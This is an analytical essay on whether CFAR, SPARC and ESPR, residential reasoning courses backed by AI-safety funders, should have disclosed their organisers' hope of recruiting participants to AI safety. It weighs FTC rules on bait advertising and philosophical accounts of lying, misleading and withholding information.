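# Disclosure and consent when general reasoning courses serve an AI-risk agenda

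## The programs, their sponsors and the complaint against them

Since 2012 a small group of nonprofit organisations in the United States and Europe has run residential courses in general reasoning. Participants practise estimating unknown quantities, weighing evidence, noticing their own biases and acting on their decisions. Many of the people who founded, taught or funded these courses also worried about advanced artificial intelligence and hoped that some participants would go on to work on its dangers. Critics say the organisers should have disclosed that hope to participants and to the parents of teenage participants. Defenders reply that a good reasoning course is just as valuable whatever its teachers privately hope for.

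An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and some researchers count advanced AI among such risks. AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, including harm to humanity as a whole. A main source of its funding is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. A cause agenda is an organiser's or funder's aim of getting participants to support or work on a particular cause. A cause-neutral organisation does not favour one social cause over others in its mission, teaching or admissions.

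### CFAR, SPARC and ESPR

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is an American nonprofit that teaches adults. Its best-known course, the mainline workshop, teaches general reasoning to the public. According to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, by co-founder Anna Salamon (2025), about 25 participants and five instructors spend four and a half days together, most of them sleeping in the same large house. The fee covers room and board and rises with income, from $2,000 for people under 25 or earning less than $75,000 a year to $5,000 for those earning more than $170,000. In a typical class, "goal factoring", participants list the goals that an activity serves and look for better ways to reach each one. Another class covers "Hamming questions": what is the most important problem in your life, and why are you not working on it? Between 2012 and 2020 CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four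 days or more, for close to two thousand people by Salamon's count. It then went quiet for about five years before announcing two pilot workshops for November 2025 and January 2026.

CFAR has also run specialised AI programs, separate from its mainline workshop. A former staff member, commenting under Salamon's post, recalled one series, AIRCS (AI Risk for Computer Scientists), as an extended job interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, and said that CFAR stated this purpose on the website. The complaint about hidden recruiting therefore applies mainly to the general workshop and the camps for teenagers.

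The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a free camp in California for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability. It first ran in August 2012, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*. Applicants must be in high school or their first year of university, and SPARC generally takes students from the eleventh grade (about age 16) upwards, according to *Aperçu de SPARC Summer Program* on the listing site Borderless. The camp used to last two weeks, but the organisers' appeal to donors, Manifund's *Supplementing Summer Program for Applied Rationality and Cognition 2026 SPARC*, now describes a ten-day program for roughly 30 students. Classes include estimation, causal inference, statistics, topology, financial markets and "AI literacy", which the organisers call "more safety oriented". The camp costs $100,000 to $150,000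 a year to run, or about $450 per student per day at the upper end.

SPARC and CFAR shared a subject and some of the same people. CFAR was the camp's fiscal sponsor, meaning it received and administered the camp's money. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016), its account of its first grant to the camp, lists five key people. Three of them held posts at CFAR, and one of the three, Andrew Critch, was also a research fellow at MIRI. All but Salamon worked on the camp without pay.

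The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) began in 2016 as EuroSPARC, an affiliate of the American camp. According to ESPR's *FAQ*, about 30 students aged 16 to 19 spend ten days at a country house in Somerset, England, with about a dozen staff. Tuition, meals and lodging are free, and travel scholarships are available. Sessions typically cover information theory, cryptography, game theory, communication skills, judgment under uncertainty and AI. FABRIC, an educational nonprofit in Prague, organises ESPR and since 2023 has also run the Program on AI and Reasoning (PAIR) for students aged 16 to 21. Students can apply to both programs on one form but may attend only one.

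### Why people worried about AI taught reasoning

The simplest argument that a course on cognitive bias can indirectly make AI safer concerns the people who will build the technology. It appears in the project summary for a grant that SPARC received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI. According to the summary, which Open Philanthropy reproduces, AI's effect on society depends on the character of the research community as well as on the state of the technology. On this view, the field is more likely to develop AI safely if more of its researchers are broad-minded, careful reasoners, so it makes sense to reach gifted students before they enter the field.

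Salamon made a related argument for adults in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016). She held that the shortage of people who endorse AI safety mattered less than the quality of "our collective epistemology", or how well people form beliefs together. Someone who has only picked up the slogan that AI is dangerous, she argued, cannot tell a useful research project from a useless one. She called her approach "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that it aimed to improve the accuracy of people's probability forecasts, which the Brier score measures, rather than to spread a message.

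The subject matter lends this argument some support. People working on global warming can look up the average temperature, but nobody can take a comparable reading of the risk from AI, so people working on that risk get little guidance from results and have to rely more on judgment. The comparison comes from a commenter on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety, and the good things* (2016), who was objecting that if nobody can measure progress on AI risk, nobody can tell whether CFAR's techniques are helping with it. Another commenter doubted that general thinking skills would add much to the work of people who already knew AI well, since knowledge of a field usually counts for more.

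Besides teaching people to think better, the programs could help by changing what talented people choose to work on. Open Philanthropy, explaining a later grant to ESPR, expected the camp to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". Better reasoning among future AI researchers could help even if no student ever heard a case for AI safety, but redirecting careers works only if some students come to care about a problem that the organisers or funders chose beforehand. The bait-and-switch charge is strongest against the attempt to redirect careers.

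The two are hard to keep apart, because reasoning skills serve any purpose. One commenter on Salamon's 2025 post credited a CFAR workshop ten years earlier with finally getting him to study how to contribute to AI capabilities, or making AI systems more powerful. He had since come to think this was a bad outcome. This is only one person's recollection, but it shows why an organiser who fears advanced AI might not be content to train able people and leave their choice of career to chance.

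### Who pays

One funder, Open Philanthropy, appears in the history of all three programs. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving 2025). Its founding partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion. Its causes include global health and farm animal welfare, and it says it has supported AI safety since 2015. Its database lists the grants to CFAR and SPARC under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". That heading may be newer than the first SPARC grant, which Open Philanthropy described in 2016 as support for organisations within the effective altruism community. A parent would not expect either description to apply to the funding of a summer camp in mathematics and decision-making.

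The programs' funding has since shifted. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* (2024) describes Open Philanthropy's August 2024 grant to SPARC as an "exit grant", the term for a funder's last payment before it withdraws. SPARC's organisers now report $120,000 from quantitative trading firms and have told donors on Manifund that they would like other sponsors as well. Trading firms hire mathematicians, so AI-safety funders are not the only sponsors with an interest in where the students later work. ESPR's organisers credit a grant from Carina Initiatives with keeping their programs free. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial compilation, lists CFAR's two largest funders as Coefficient Giving, with more than $3.5 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with more than $1.6 million.

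CFAR also gets part of its income from fees. Adults who pay several thousand dollars for a workshop are customers, and can ask for a refund if it disappoints them. Students at SPARC or ESPR have more reason to wonder what the funder wants in return, because their place is an expensive gift from a third party.

### The bait-and-switch charge

The complaint against the reasoning programs is that they ran a bait-and-switch, drawing people in with an offer of general education and then recruiting them to a cause they had not been told about. A sympathetic commenter on Salamon's December 2016 follow-up summarized the pattern as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk). A participant in a May 2016 CFAR workshop wrote, in the discussion of Salamon's earlier post, that they had gone partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be separate". A former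 student recommending the SPARC camp in *SPARC applications are now live* wrote that people around CFAR had started it to interest mathematics students in effective altruism and in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, but that its focus had since widened.

In the comments under Salamon's 2025 announcement, Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR for three years until 2019, alleged that certain staff members had "various agendas (which were often not made explicit)" and sometimes put these ahead of participants' interests. He did not use the phrase "bait-and-switch", his complaint was not only about AI, and he thought that over 95 per cent of participants had met no such problem. Salamon rejected the description. She replied that when she had an agenda, such as AI safety recruiting, that bore on her dealings with a particular participant, she had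 generally told that person. Both accounts come from memory, and Sabien gave no specific incidents because he said he was not free to. Even if Salamon's account is accurate, participants who learn of an agenda during the workshop have already applied, paid and travelled. Salamon also warned that many people come out of such a workshop "at least a little changed", in ways that are not all deliberate, so the timing of disclosure matters more than it would for an evening lecture.

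The charge therefore needs dividing into four questions, since the same program can do well on one and badly on another.

1. Did the organisers disclose the AI content? This is a matter of what the website, the application form and the timetable told people about classes and talks on AI.
2. Did the organisers disclose their own aim? A timetable with an AI class on it, beside cryptography and game theory, does not tell a student that the teachers hope some of the class will make AI safety their career.
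3. Did anyone disclose the funder's purpose? A funder's name is only part of the answer, because few families could infer from "Carina Initiatives" or "Open Philanthropy" what the money was for. PAIR's *FAQs* pose the question of how the camp is funded and then name no funder at all.
4. Did the aim affect admission or follow-up? Organisers with a cause agenda might prefer applicants who seem likely to take up the cause, or stay in closer touch with those who do. CFAR's older guidance on financial aid, for instance, mentioned "people on career paths to have large impacts in important fields" among those who receive it. That wording might cover AI safety researchers or might simply describe ambitious people, and only the actual decisions could settle which.

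CFAR's history complicates the second question. CFAR long described its mission as cause-neutral, then revised it in December 2016 to focus partly on AI safety (LessWrong, *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, 2016). A participant from 2014 and one from 2018 may sincerely remember CFAR telling them quite different things.

Some people argue that the organisers misled participants, because anyone deciding whether to spend several days in the care of these teachers would want to know what the teachers hoped participants would go on to do. Others reply that a private motive isn't deceptive if the course delivers the teaching it advertised and leaves participants free to reach their own conclusions. A third group is more concerned with how such programs should run, and wants organisers either to disclose the AI-risk agenda at the start or to leave recruiting to a separate organisation.

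## The case that participants were misled

One of the plainest statements of the charge came from a commenter who had once helped run children's holidays for a Christian organisation. The commenter had been uncomfortable that many of the team cared most about making converts, and felt the same way on reading about ESPR. The commenter wrote that it was fine for staff to hope students would become more altruistic, but that if this became the event's real purpose, staff were getting students there "under false pretences so as to manipulate them". The commenter said a staff member's account made it sound as if this had happened, but did not claim that it had.

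Owen Shen wrote that account, *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*. He attended the 2016 camp as a student, then handled part of admissions and worked as a counsellor in 2017. He had originally wanted ESPR "to churn out people" motivated to work on effective altruism and on rationality itself. He spoke only for himself, and he told the commenter that other staff had resisted pushing any agenda and that the camp had mostly done what it advertised. His hopes were for effective altruism in general rather than AI safety, but the complaint is the same in either case.

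### The rule against bait advertising

The phrase "bait-and-switch" comes from retailing. The US Federal Trade Commission has had Guides Against Bait Advertising since 1967, and they are still listed in the Code of Federal Regulations. The guides (*16 CFR Part 238*) define bait advertising as an "alluring but insincere offer" of something the advertiser does not want to sell. For example, a shop might advertise a cheap sewing machine and then talk everyone who asks for it into buying a more expensive one. The guides treat any form of public notice as advertising, so a website would count.

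Two of the provisions help the critics. Under section 238.2(b), "the law is violated if the first contact or interview is secured by deception", even if the buyer later learns the true facts. A closing note adds that a shop may be running a bait scheme even if it sells some of the advertised goods, since those sales can be a by-product that makes the operation look legitimate. By analogy, organisers could not clear themselves just by showing that they taught the advertised classes or explained their hopes on the third day.

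The analogy has a serious weakness, because a bait advertiser does not want to sell the advertised goods, whereas CFAR, SPARC and ESPR evidently do want to teach reasoning. For the definition to apply, a critic would have to show that the teaching was incidental to the recruiting. The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) cites a closer precedent, a case against Encyclopaedia Britannica over sales representatives who misrepresented why they were contacting people. Customers learned the truth before they bought anything, but the FTC still treated these "door openers" as deceptive. The fault lay in hiding the purpose of the approach, which is also what critics of the reasoning programs complain about.

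None of this makes a free camp illegal. The Guides deal with sellers, buyers and merchandise, and the statute behind them covers deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", as the FTC restated in the Federal Register (2016). SPARC and ESPR sell their students nothing, and ESPR takes place in England. CFAR sells its mainline workshop, so the wording fits it better, but CFAR is a nonprofit, and the FTC may have no authority over it. Guides of this kind also have limited legal force. A Lumen Learning textbook describes the FTC's companion guides on pricing as "not themselves law" but as clues to how the agency will act. In 1983 the FTC also stated the first-contact rule more cautiously, writing that the law "may be violated" when the truth is disclosed later.

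Critics can still borrow the reasoning of the federal pricing guides. One of them, published beside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Guides Against Bait Advertising* (2014), requires a seller who offers a "free" item with a purchase to make all the conditions clear at the outset. A SPARC student buys nothing and takes on no formal obligation, but an explanation of the funder's hopes is likewise most useful before a family accepts the place.

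### The argument in four steps

The moral argument does not depend on any statute. It has four premises:

1. An offer of general reasoning training that leaves out the organisers' cause agenda is a half-truth, meaning a statement that is true as far as it goes but misleads by what it leaves out.
2. The omitted aim is a material fact, one that would reasonably affect a person's decision to take part.
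3. Leaving it out helps the organisers recruit.
4. When participants do learn of it, friendships, travel and isolation have already made leaving costly.

If all four are true, the organisers gained recruits by withholding something those recruits would have wanted to know. The usual reply is that nobody forced participants to agree with anything. No one has alleged otherwise, but this reply doesn't address whether information was withheld.

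According to the FTC, a half-truth can deceive when a seller's literally true words create a reasonable but false expectation and the seller omits the fact that would correct it. The agency adds that "not all omissions are deceptive", even where consumers would benefit from the information. Critics therefore have to identify an expectation that the offer created. The most likely one is that people who teach "rationality" have no stake in which cause their students end up supporting.

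The EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* page quotes ESPR's description of itself as a workshop for "mathematically talented students with a desire to understand themselves and the world". The same page says Open Philanthropy had given the camp $510,000 by July 2022. Open Philanthropy's own description of the camp is about orienting students to high-impact problems. Both descriptions may be accurate, but a parent who saw only ESPR's would have missed something the funder cared about.

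Two cases in the FTC's statement show that the critics would need to prove what participants assumed about the courses. In 1975 the agency ruled against Peacock Buick, a car dealer that sold nearly new used cars at close to list price without revealing how previous users had treated them. Buyers would naturally assume that the cars had not had hard use, so the dealer's silence misled them. A year later, in the Leonard Porter case, the agency dismissed a complaint that buyers would think Alaska Natives had made unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska by hand, because the FTC's lawyers had not shown that buyers assumed this.

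Whether a reasoning camp is more like the car or the craft goods depends on what applicants expected, which is a question of fact. The participant who went to CFAR in 2016 partly because it was separate from MIRI clearly had such an expectation, but that is one person. The critics' case is stronger wherever CFAR called itself cause-neutral, because CFAR then created the expectation itself. Replying that nobody was forced to agree does not address this point, since applicants form their expectations before they meet an instructor.

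Shen's account complicates the critics' case. He recalled that ESPR launched with "a fairly vague mission statement" to bring in people from many places, and that staff with conflicting goals could all support it. He wanted students to get more involved in effective altruism, while others wanted them to explore new ideas playfully. A camp with a divided staff may have no single aim to disclose, but it could still tell applicants that some of its staff hope to interest them in a cause.

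The FTC treats a fact as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice, whether or not the consumer's preferences are justified. Under that test, the organisers' aim could be material even if AI risk is real and people who are wary of the subject are mistaken.

The harder objection is that teachers do not normally have to declare their motives. People don't expect a tennis coach, for example, to say they hope to find a champion. The FTC presumes that facts about a product's purpose are material, but its example is whether an air conditioner can cool a room on very hot, humid days. That concerns what the product does, while the critics are asking why someone provides it.

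Critics can answer that a tennis player could guess what the coach hopes for, while few people would guess from the title of a reasoning course that its teachers hoped to influence their choice of career. This seems to me the better argument, but it shows only that the aim could matter to applicants. Whether it did is an empirical question, and the FTC accepts surveys and credible testimony as evidence on such questions. Some participants do say that an AI label would have put them off. Anyone who would have stayed home if they had known the aim has lost several days, and perhaps a fee, even if the course changed none of their opinions.

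Omitting the AI-safety aim from a workshop's advertisement gains recruits if it brings in people who would otherwise have stayed away and some of them are later persuaded. Suppose that 100 people attend, that ten of them would have declined if they had known the aim, and that two of those ten go on to work on AI safety. The organisers have gained two recruits by depriving ten people of an informed choice. If nobody would have declined, the organisers could have disclosed the aim without losing any recruits.

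Such silence would fail a standard that Salamon herself endorsed. In *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, she wrote that CFAR should do nothing that would "work less well if the algorithm behind it were known". This is a version of the publicity test, the rule that a method of influence is acceptable only if it would still work when the people influenced knew about it. An advertisement fails this test if it recruits better because readers don't know its purpose.

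There is little evidence that silence worked this way. Shen estimated that about 17 per cent of the 2017 students, roughly six people, got a lot out of ESPR as an introduction to effective altruism and rationality. Most of the students who benefited most in this respect had already encountered the ideas before the camp. These are one counsellor's impressions, but they suggest that ESPR that year mostly deepened an existing interest. If so, hiding the aim from newcomers would have achieved very little.

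The critics can argue that participants were misled without proving that anyone planned the omission. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, and an organisation can mislead people through carelessness. Salamon attributed most gaps of this kind to poor planning rather than "strategic deviousness". If that is true, the organisers are less blameworthy, but participants were no better informed.

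The usual reply has some force here, because people persuaded by a good argument have exercised their own judgment and may be glad they came. But their gratitude doesn't reflect the views of participants who would have declined had they known about the agenda and who were never persuaded.

An instructor who explains on the second evening that she hopes some of the group will work on AI safety is telling the truth, but too late, because the participants have already paid and travelled. Even the encyclopedia customers heard the truth before they paid.

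A refund would only partly repair this. In a case against the retailer Sears, the FTC held that a money-back guarantee was no defence to deceptive advertising, because it did not compensate customers for the time and expense of returning a large purchase. Leaving a residential course takes effort too. A 17-year-old at a country house abroad, away from the people they would normally ask for advice, would have to explain the decision to staff, phone home, rearrange a flight and give up new friends halfway through. People made similar complaints about recruiting by the Unification Church, though that setting was far more extreme.

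Someone who rejected the aim when applying could have closed the web page, but a participant who learns of it during the course must either give up the rest of the week or stay and disagree among people who hope to change their mind. How often this happened depends on when staff disclosed their aims, and Duncan Sabien's and Salamon's recollections of that conflict.

### The argument from immersion

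A further argument is that, even if a course recruits nobody, its participants have more need than a lecture audience to know what the instructor wants. They examine their own beliefs and goals with the instructor's help, and advice about what to do with their lives is much harder to check against other sources than a lecturer's claims.

An instructor's views could matter in CFAR's class on Hamming questions, in which participants name the most important problem in their lives. If the instructor privately believes that AI is the most important problem in the world, that belief may unintentionally influence which answers get a follow-up question. A participant who doesn't know of the belief can't allow for it, and will probably take the extra interest as a neutral judgment of the answer.

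The cause can also affect what a course teaches. Salamon has acknowledged that her concern about AI influenced what she wanted in CFAR's curriculum, and participants cannot easily notice a slant in the methods they are learning.

Participants need protection from manipulation during the course, when they have only begun to practise the skills it teaches. Defenders may reply that training in reasoning makes people harder to manipulate, but perhaps it does so only in the long run.

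The students' age strengthens the argument. The FTC judges an advertisement by its effect on an ordinary member of the group it addresses. In a case about toys, it agreed that children are "unqualified by age or experience" to expect exaggeration, while it judges drug advertisements aimed at doctors by what doctors know. The students at SPARC and ESPR don't fit neatly into either group. They may be better at probability than most adults, but a 16-year-old can be gifted at mathematics without knowing who pays for a summer camp or why.

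Testimony is needed to establish whether instructors steered people, because a timetable would not show it. The argument for disclosure holds even if they steered nobody, since participants could not have known that at the time. Without some limit, though, the argument would require every camp counsellor to disclose their politics. Critics could limit it to aims that an organisation or its funder pursues through the course, but it would then not cover an individual staff member's private hopes, such as Shen's in 2017.

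## The case that a private motive does not make teaching dishonest

Defenders of the reasoning programs can accept that some teachers hoped to interest students in AI safety and still deny that those teachers deceived anyone. This defence depends on the difference between telling people something false and not telling them something, a distinction philosophers have studied closely.

### Lying, misleading and withholding

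James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement you believe to be false to another person, intending that person to believe it. Under this definition, nobody can lie by omission, because a lie requires a statement. Silence counts as a statement only where it has an agreed meaning. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because the court took his silence for a "no".

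An organiser who advertises a reasoning course, teaches it and never mentions AI has therefore told no lie, but people can deceive without lying. The philosopher Thomas Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and a true statement can do that. In one of Mahon's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out that she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate half-truth a palter. Carson uses "mislead" more broadly, for causing a false belief on purpose or by accident.

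Withholding information may leave a person ignorant without leaving them mistaken. Mahon points out that not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Likewise, a student who has never wondered what the teachers hope to achieve is ignorant of their aim, while one who assumes that they have no cause to promote is mistaken about it.

Some philosophers give this difference less weight. Mahon, in *Secrets vs. Lies*, reports that Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted letting someone remain without a true belief as deception, though the least bad kind. Don Fallis argues that leaving people ignorant is "arguably on the same ethical footing" as deceiving them, because it also manipulates what they know and so what they do. If Fallis is right, the defence starts from a weak premise. Mahon replies that, on Fallis's view, there is no moral difference between hiding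 a fatal illness from your children and not mentioning it to a stranger on a plane.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul argues against the idea that it is better to mislead than to lie. Her best-known example is Bill Clinton's statement about Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", which was true if the relationship had already ended. One defence of such statements is that a liar is fully responsible for the listener's false belief, while someone who misleads shares responsibility with the listener, who draws the false conclusion. Saul answers that a mugger is no less to blame when the victim has wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. A reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds the comparison imperfect, since a listener has to form a belief, while a mugging victim need not do anything. MacAulay and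 Stainton (2013), in their review of the book, also disagree with Saul and think that lying is generally worse.

The dispute over whether lying is worse than misleading matters less for the reasoning programs than it might seem, because misleading people can be wrong either way. Organisers therefore cannot defend an advertisement just by pointing out that every sentence in it is true. They have to show that they withheld information without misleading anyone, and that they were entitled to withhold it.

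### When silence wrongs someone

People often withhold information without wronging anyone. Mahon calls this reticence when the information is irrelevant to the purpose of the conversation. A passenger who chats to a stranger on a plane without mentioning their salary is being reticent and does not wrong the stranger. Withholding something you believe to be relevant is keeping a secret, which Mahon argues needs a justification. Many secrets are justified, such as plans for a surprise party or the identities of a journal's reviewers.

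Carson writes that he would not be keeping a neighbour in the dark by failing to mention that he was once a Cub Scout. He would be if he knew the neighbour wanted some information that he could easily give, or if he held a position in which people expected him to give it. He also says that withholding information amounts to deception where there is a "clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" to inform, as when a tax adviser knows of a legitimate exemption and doesn't tell the client about it. Mahon, in *Lying and Deception* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews), doubts that the adviser must have intended to deceive, but the adviser has let the client down either way.

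An instructor who teaches probability and privately worries about AI seems close to the Cub Scout. A director who seeks funding by saying the camp will steer gifted students towards AI safety is much closer to the tax adviser, because parents rely on the director to explain what the camp is for.

Mahon's account is more lenient towards organisers in one respect, because he defines a secret by what the speaker believes is relevant. An organiser who sincerely thought the aim irrelevant therefore kept no secret, even if every applicant would have disagreed. This affects how much blame the organiser deserves, but the applicants still lacked the information.

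Carson also proposes a version of the Golden Rule. If I claim treating someone a certain way is permissible, I cannot consistently object when others treat me, or someone I love, the same way in similar circumstances. An organiser could apply this by imagining their own daughter at a debating camp whose founders hope to recruit her for a political party they haven't mentioned. An organiser who would object to that cannot consistently defend the same silence about AI.

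### Students received the skills they were promised

The most direct defence is that participants got what they came for. If they wanted to make better estimates and decisions, and learned to do so, they seem to have no more reason to complain than a patient cured by a doctor who hoped to become famous.

The recollections of Leah, who taught at CFAR for a year, lend this some support. She described her job to outsiders as teaching "defensive driving for your brain". She counted a workshop as successful if participants became more comfortable reasoning under uncertainty, more willing to try long shots that take little effort or money, and better at examining conflicting desires. None of these goals requires a student to care about AI. This is one instructor's view of an early period, but it suggests the general teaching had a purpose apart from AI risk.

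However, the argument fails if organisers chose the skills because they lead to the organisers' conclusion. Salamon has said she wanted CFAR to teach Bayesian reasoning, a method of revising probabilities in light of evidence, partly because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk. That alone does not make the teaching slanted, since the same method helps a doctor interpret a blood test. A better check is whether a teacher with no interest in AI would have taught roughly the same material, including the objections to it.

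In a class on expected value, students learn to multiply the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake. With enough at stake, even a tiny probability of human extinction can outweigh every other concern. Many people distrust this kind of calculation, and a fair class would explain why. A class that left out the objections would present a method that favours one cause as general reasoning, and students would not get what the course promised.

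### Every teacher has motives

A second defence is that a duty to declare motives would have no clear limit. Tennis coaches would have to declare that they hope to find a champion, and donors that they want gratitude or a good reputation. Listing every motive would tell parents little, and some of the disclosures would intrude on the staff's privacy. Mahon quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that only "a maniac will express absolutely everything to anyone".

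The ethics of selling offers some support for a limited duty to disclose. Lee's *Carson* summarises the theory in Carson's *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales* (2015) as four main duties: salespeople should warn buyers of hazards, refrain from lying and deception, answer questions about the product forthrightly, and avoid steering customers towards purchases they are likely to regret. These duties do not generally require salespeople to volunteer everything a buyer might like to know. If teachers have similar duties, a SPARC instructor could keep quiet about AI safety until a parent asked, but would then have to answer forthrightly.

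But parents are unlikely to ask about an aim they don't suspect. Holley (1998), in *Information Disclosure in Sales*, argues for a more demanding rule that sellers must disclose what a buyer would need to judge the purchase reasonably. This is close to the idea of a material fact, which is also used in law, and it answers the worry that the list of things to disclose would be endless. An instructor wouldn't have to disclose their taste in novels, but the rule could well cover a funder's plan to influence students' careers. Some cases will be borderline, but that doesn't justify withholding facts that are clearly material.

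The argument that everyone has motives does show that any disclosure rule has to be even-handed. If SPARC should tell families that an AI-safety funder hopes to influence students' careers, it should also tell them when a trading firm pays for the camp in the hope of hiring students. Singling out AI safety because it is an unusual cause would be hard to justify.

If a student asks directly about an organiser's motive, there is little doubt that a true but misleading answer is dishonest. *Artful Paltering*, by Norton and Schweitzer, reports two pilot studies and six experiments on people who use true statements to give a false impression, and finds that this is common in negotiation. Those who did it tended to think they had told the truth, while their counterparts felt misled and judged the behaviour especially unethical when it came in reply to a direct question. Applying for a summer camp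 is not a negotiation, so the findings may not carry over exactly, but they suggest how an organiser and a former student could disagree about the same conversation without either of them lying.

### Staff members disagree about the aim

CFAR, like ESPR, may have had no single aim to disclose, because its staff were divided. Leah recalled that some of her colleagues worked at CFAR because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk, whereas she did not. A statement that CFAR's instructors taught to recruit people to AI safety would have been false of her. Outsiders can also overstate an organisation's unity. Davey (2018), in *Teaching Today's AI Students To Be Tomorrow's Ethical Leaders*, called ESPR "explicitly focused on AI risk", although Shen recalled colleagues there with conflicting goals.

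This is a good reason not to invent a common purpose, but CFAR could still have written that some instructors taught there to reduce existential risk and others had different reasons. Leah says her colleagues' motive was clear to her while she worked there, so the information was not hard to find.

Applicants have more reason to know what the people who choose the students and set the curriculum hope to achieve than to know a visiting lecturer's views. If a funder has stated its purpose in writing, the organisers can repeat it, whatever the staff think of it.

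### Better reasoners can reject the cause

The defence that best fits these programs is that learning to reason protects students from their teachers, because students who can examine arguments can also examine the argument for AI safety and reject it. A recruiter who wanted obedient followers would be unlikely to begin by teaching them to spot confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

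Yan Zhang, then SPARC's director, told Davey in the 2018 interview that SPARC's instructors taught the core ideas of effective altruism and discussed it often, but "we don't push the students to become EA". He preferred to "expose them to good ideas", which he thought was healthier mentorship. Davey added that instructors did not push students towards AI either, although the camp had held more than ten classes on machine learning, AI safety and existential risk over the previous two summers. Zhang said SPARC's official aim was to produce future leaders in any field, including medicine and law. In 2017 the camp made half of its classes optional.

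All of this is compatible with an open-minded camp, but it is weak evidence of one. The Future of Life Institute, which had funded SPARC, published the interview in a series about its own AI safety grants, and Davey quotes no student on whether they felt pushed. Optional classes also protect students less than they might appear to, because a student can skip a lecture on AI more easily than a conversation with an instructor they admire. The founders thought that conversations after class often mattered more than the classes, and deliberately made room for one-on-one time and group discussion.

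Even if Zhang was entirely right, he was answering a complaint about pressure, not the complaint about disclosure.

Sound conclusions also depend on which evidence and arguments people hear. A jury that weighs evidence well can still reach the wrong verdict if it hears only the prosecution. Students at a reasoning camp need to hear the strongest arguments from people who think that the risk from AI is exaggerated, or that effective altruism sets the wrong priorities. The guest speakers Davey mentions came from academia and from organisations including Open Philanthropy, OpenAI, Dropbox and Quora. A short article would not list every speaker, so critics may have spoken too, but nothing in it suggests that SPARC sought them out.

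The argument that the courses teach better reasoning also supports telling students the aim behind them. SPARC taught students about selection bias, the error of drawing conclusions from examples without allowing for how they were chosen. To apply that lesson to the camp itself, students need to know who chose the classes and speakers, and why. If the teachers withheld their aim, students would lack some of that information.

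### How much of the defence survives

Having a private motive does not make the organisers liars, unless they said something they knew to be untrue. Nor does it make instructors like Leah dishonest, because they do not owe participants an explanation of why they took the job. Even an instructor who does worry about AI may reasonably keep that private while teaching a fair class on probability, as long as no one asks and the worry does not affect how they treat particular students.

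This argument is a much weaker defence of the people in charge. A director's hope that students will work on AI safety stops being private once it influences who gets a place, what the camp teaches or how the director asks donors for money. For CFAR, SPARC and ESPR, much therefore depends on what the organisers wrote to applicants and donors, and when.

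## The case for declaring the cause, and the case for separating teaching from recruiting

Directors who hope to interest people in AI safety can announce that hope before anyone applies, or leave the recruiting to a different organisation. CFAR's supporters argued over both options in December 2016, after CFAR gave up its cause-neutral mission. Some objectors shared Anna Salamon's worry about AI, but told her that AI safety was so important that CFAR should stay neutral, because an explicit focus might make some participants wary. In *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, Salamon chose to declare the focus anyway and keep the parts of neutrality that protect participants.

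### Salamon's commitments

Her first commitment was that CFAR would tell participants whatever they "from their vantage point, would want to know", even if its staff thought the information likely to lead people to the wrong conclusion. Under this commitment, unlike under Mahon's account of secrets, sincerely thinking a fact irrelevant does not excuse an organiser for withholding it.

A commenter under Salamon's post explained the commitment with an example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, who favours high taxes and a strong welfare state, what she knows about a policy question. Alice could give him all the evidence for her own side, all the relevant evidence she has, or all the evidence that someone with Bob's preconceptions would find credible. The commenter took Salamon to be promising the second or even the third. Salamon appears to have replied, agreeing or at least promising to "seriously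 attempt this".

CFAR's second commitment was to introduce participants to skilled thinkers they would want to talk to, whatever those thinkers believed, and to let participants' views develop in either direction. If CFAR kept it, this would address the worry that students trained to weigh evidence might hear only one side.

Salamon's third commitment was to cooperate with each student's "extrapolated volition", a term from writing on AI safety for what a person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. On its own this would give organisers a lot of freedom, since an instructor could decide that any thoughtful enough student would want to work on AI. Salamon limited that freedom by tying the commitment to the values and beliefs the student arrives with. She also concluded from it that CFAR should use no method that would work less well if people knew about it, and that it should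 run workshops that good people with varied views would, on reflection, still want to attend.

She expected a declared mission to make honesty easier. She said she had "goofed this up" with two colleagues who had joined CFAR in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation.

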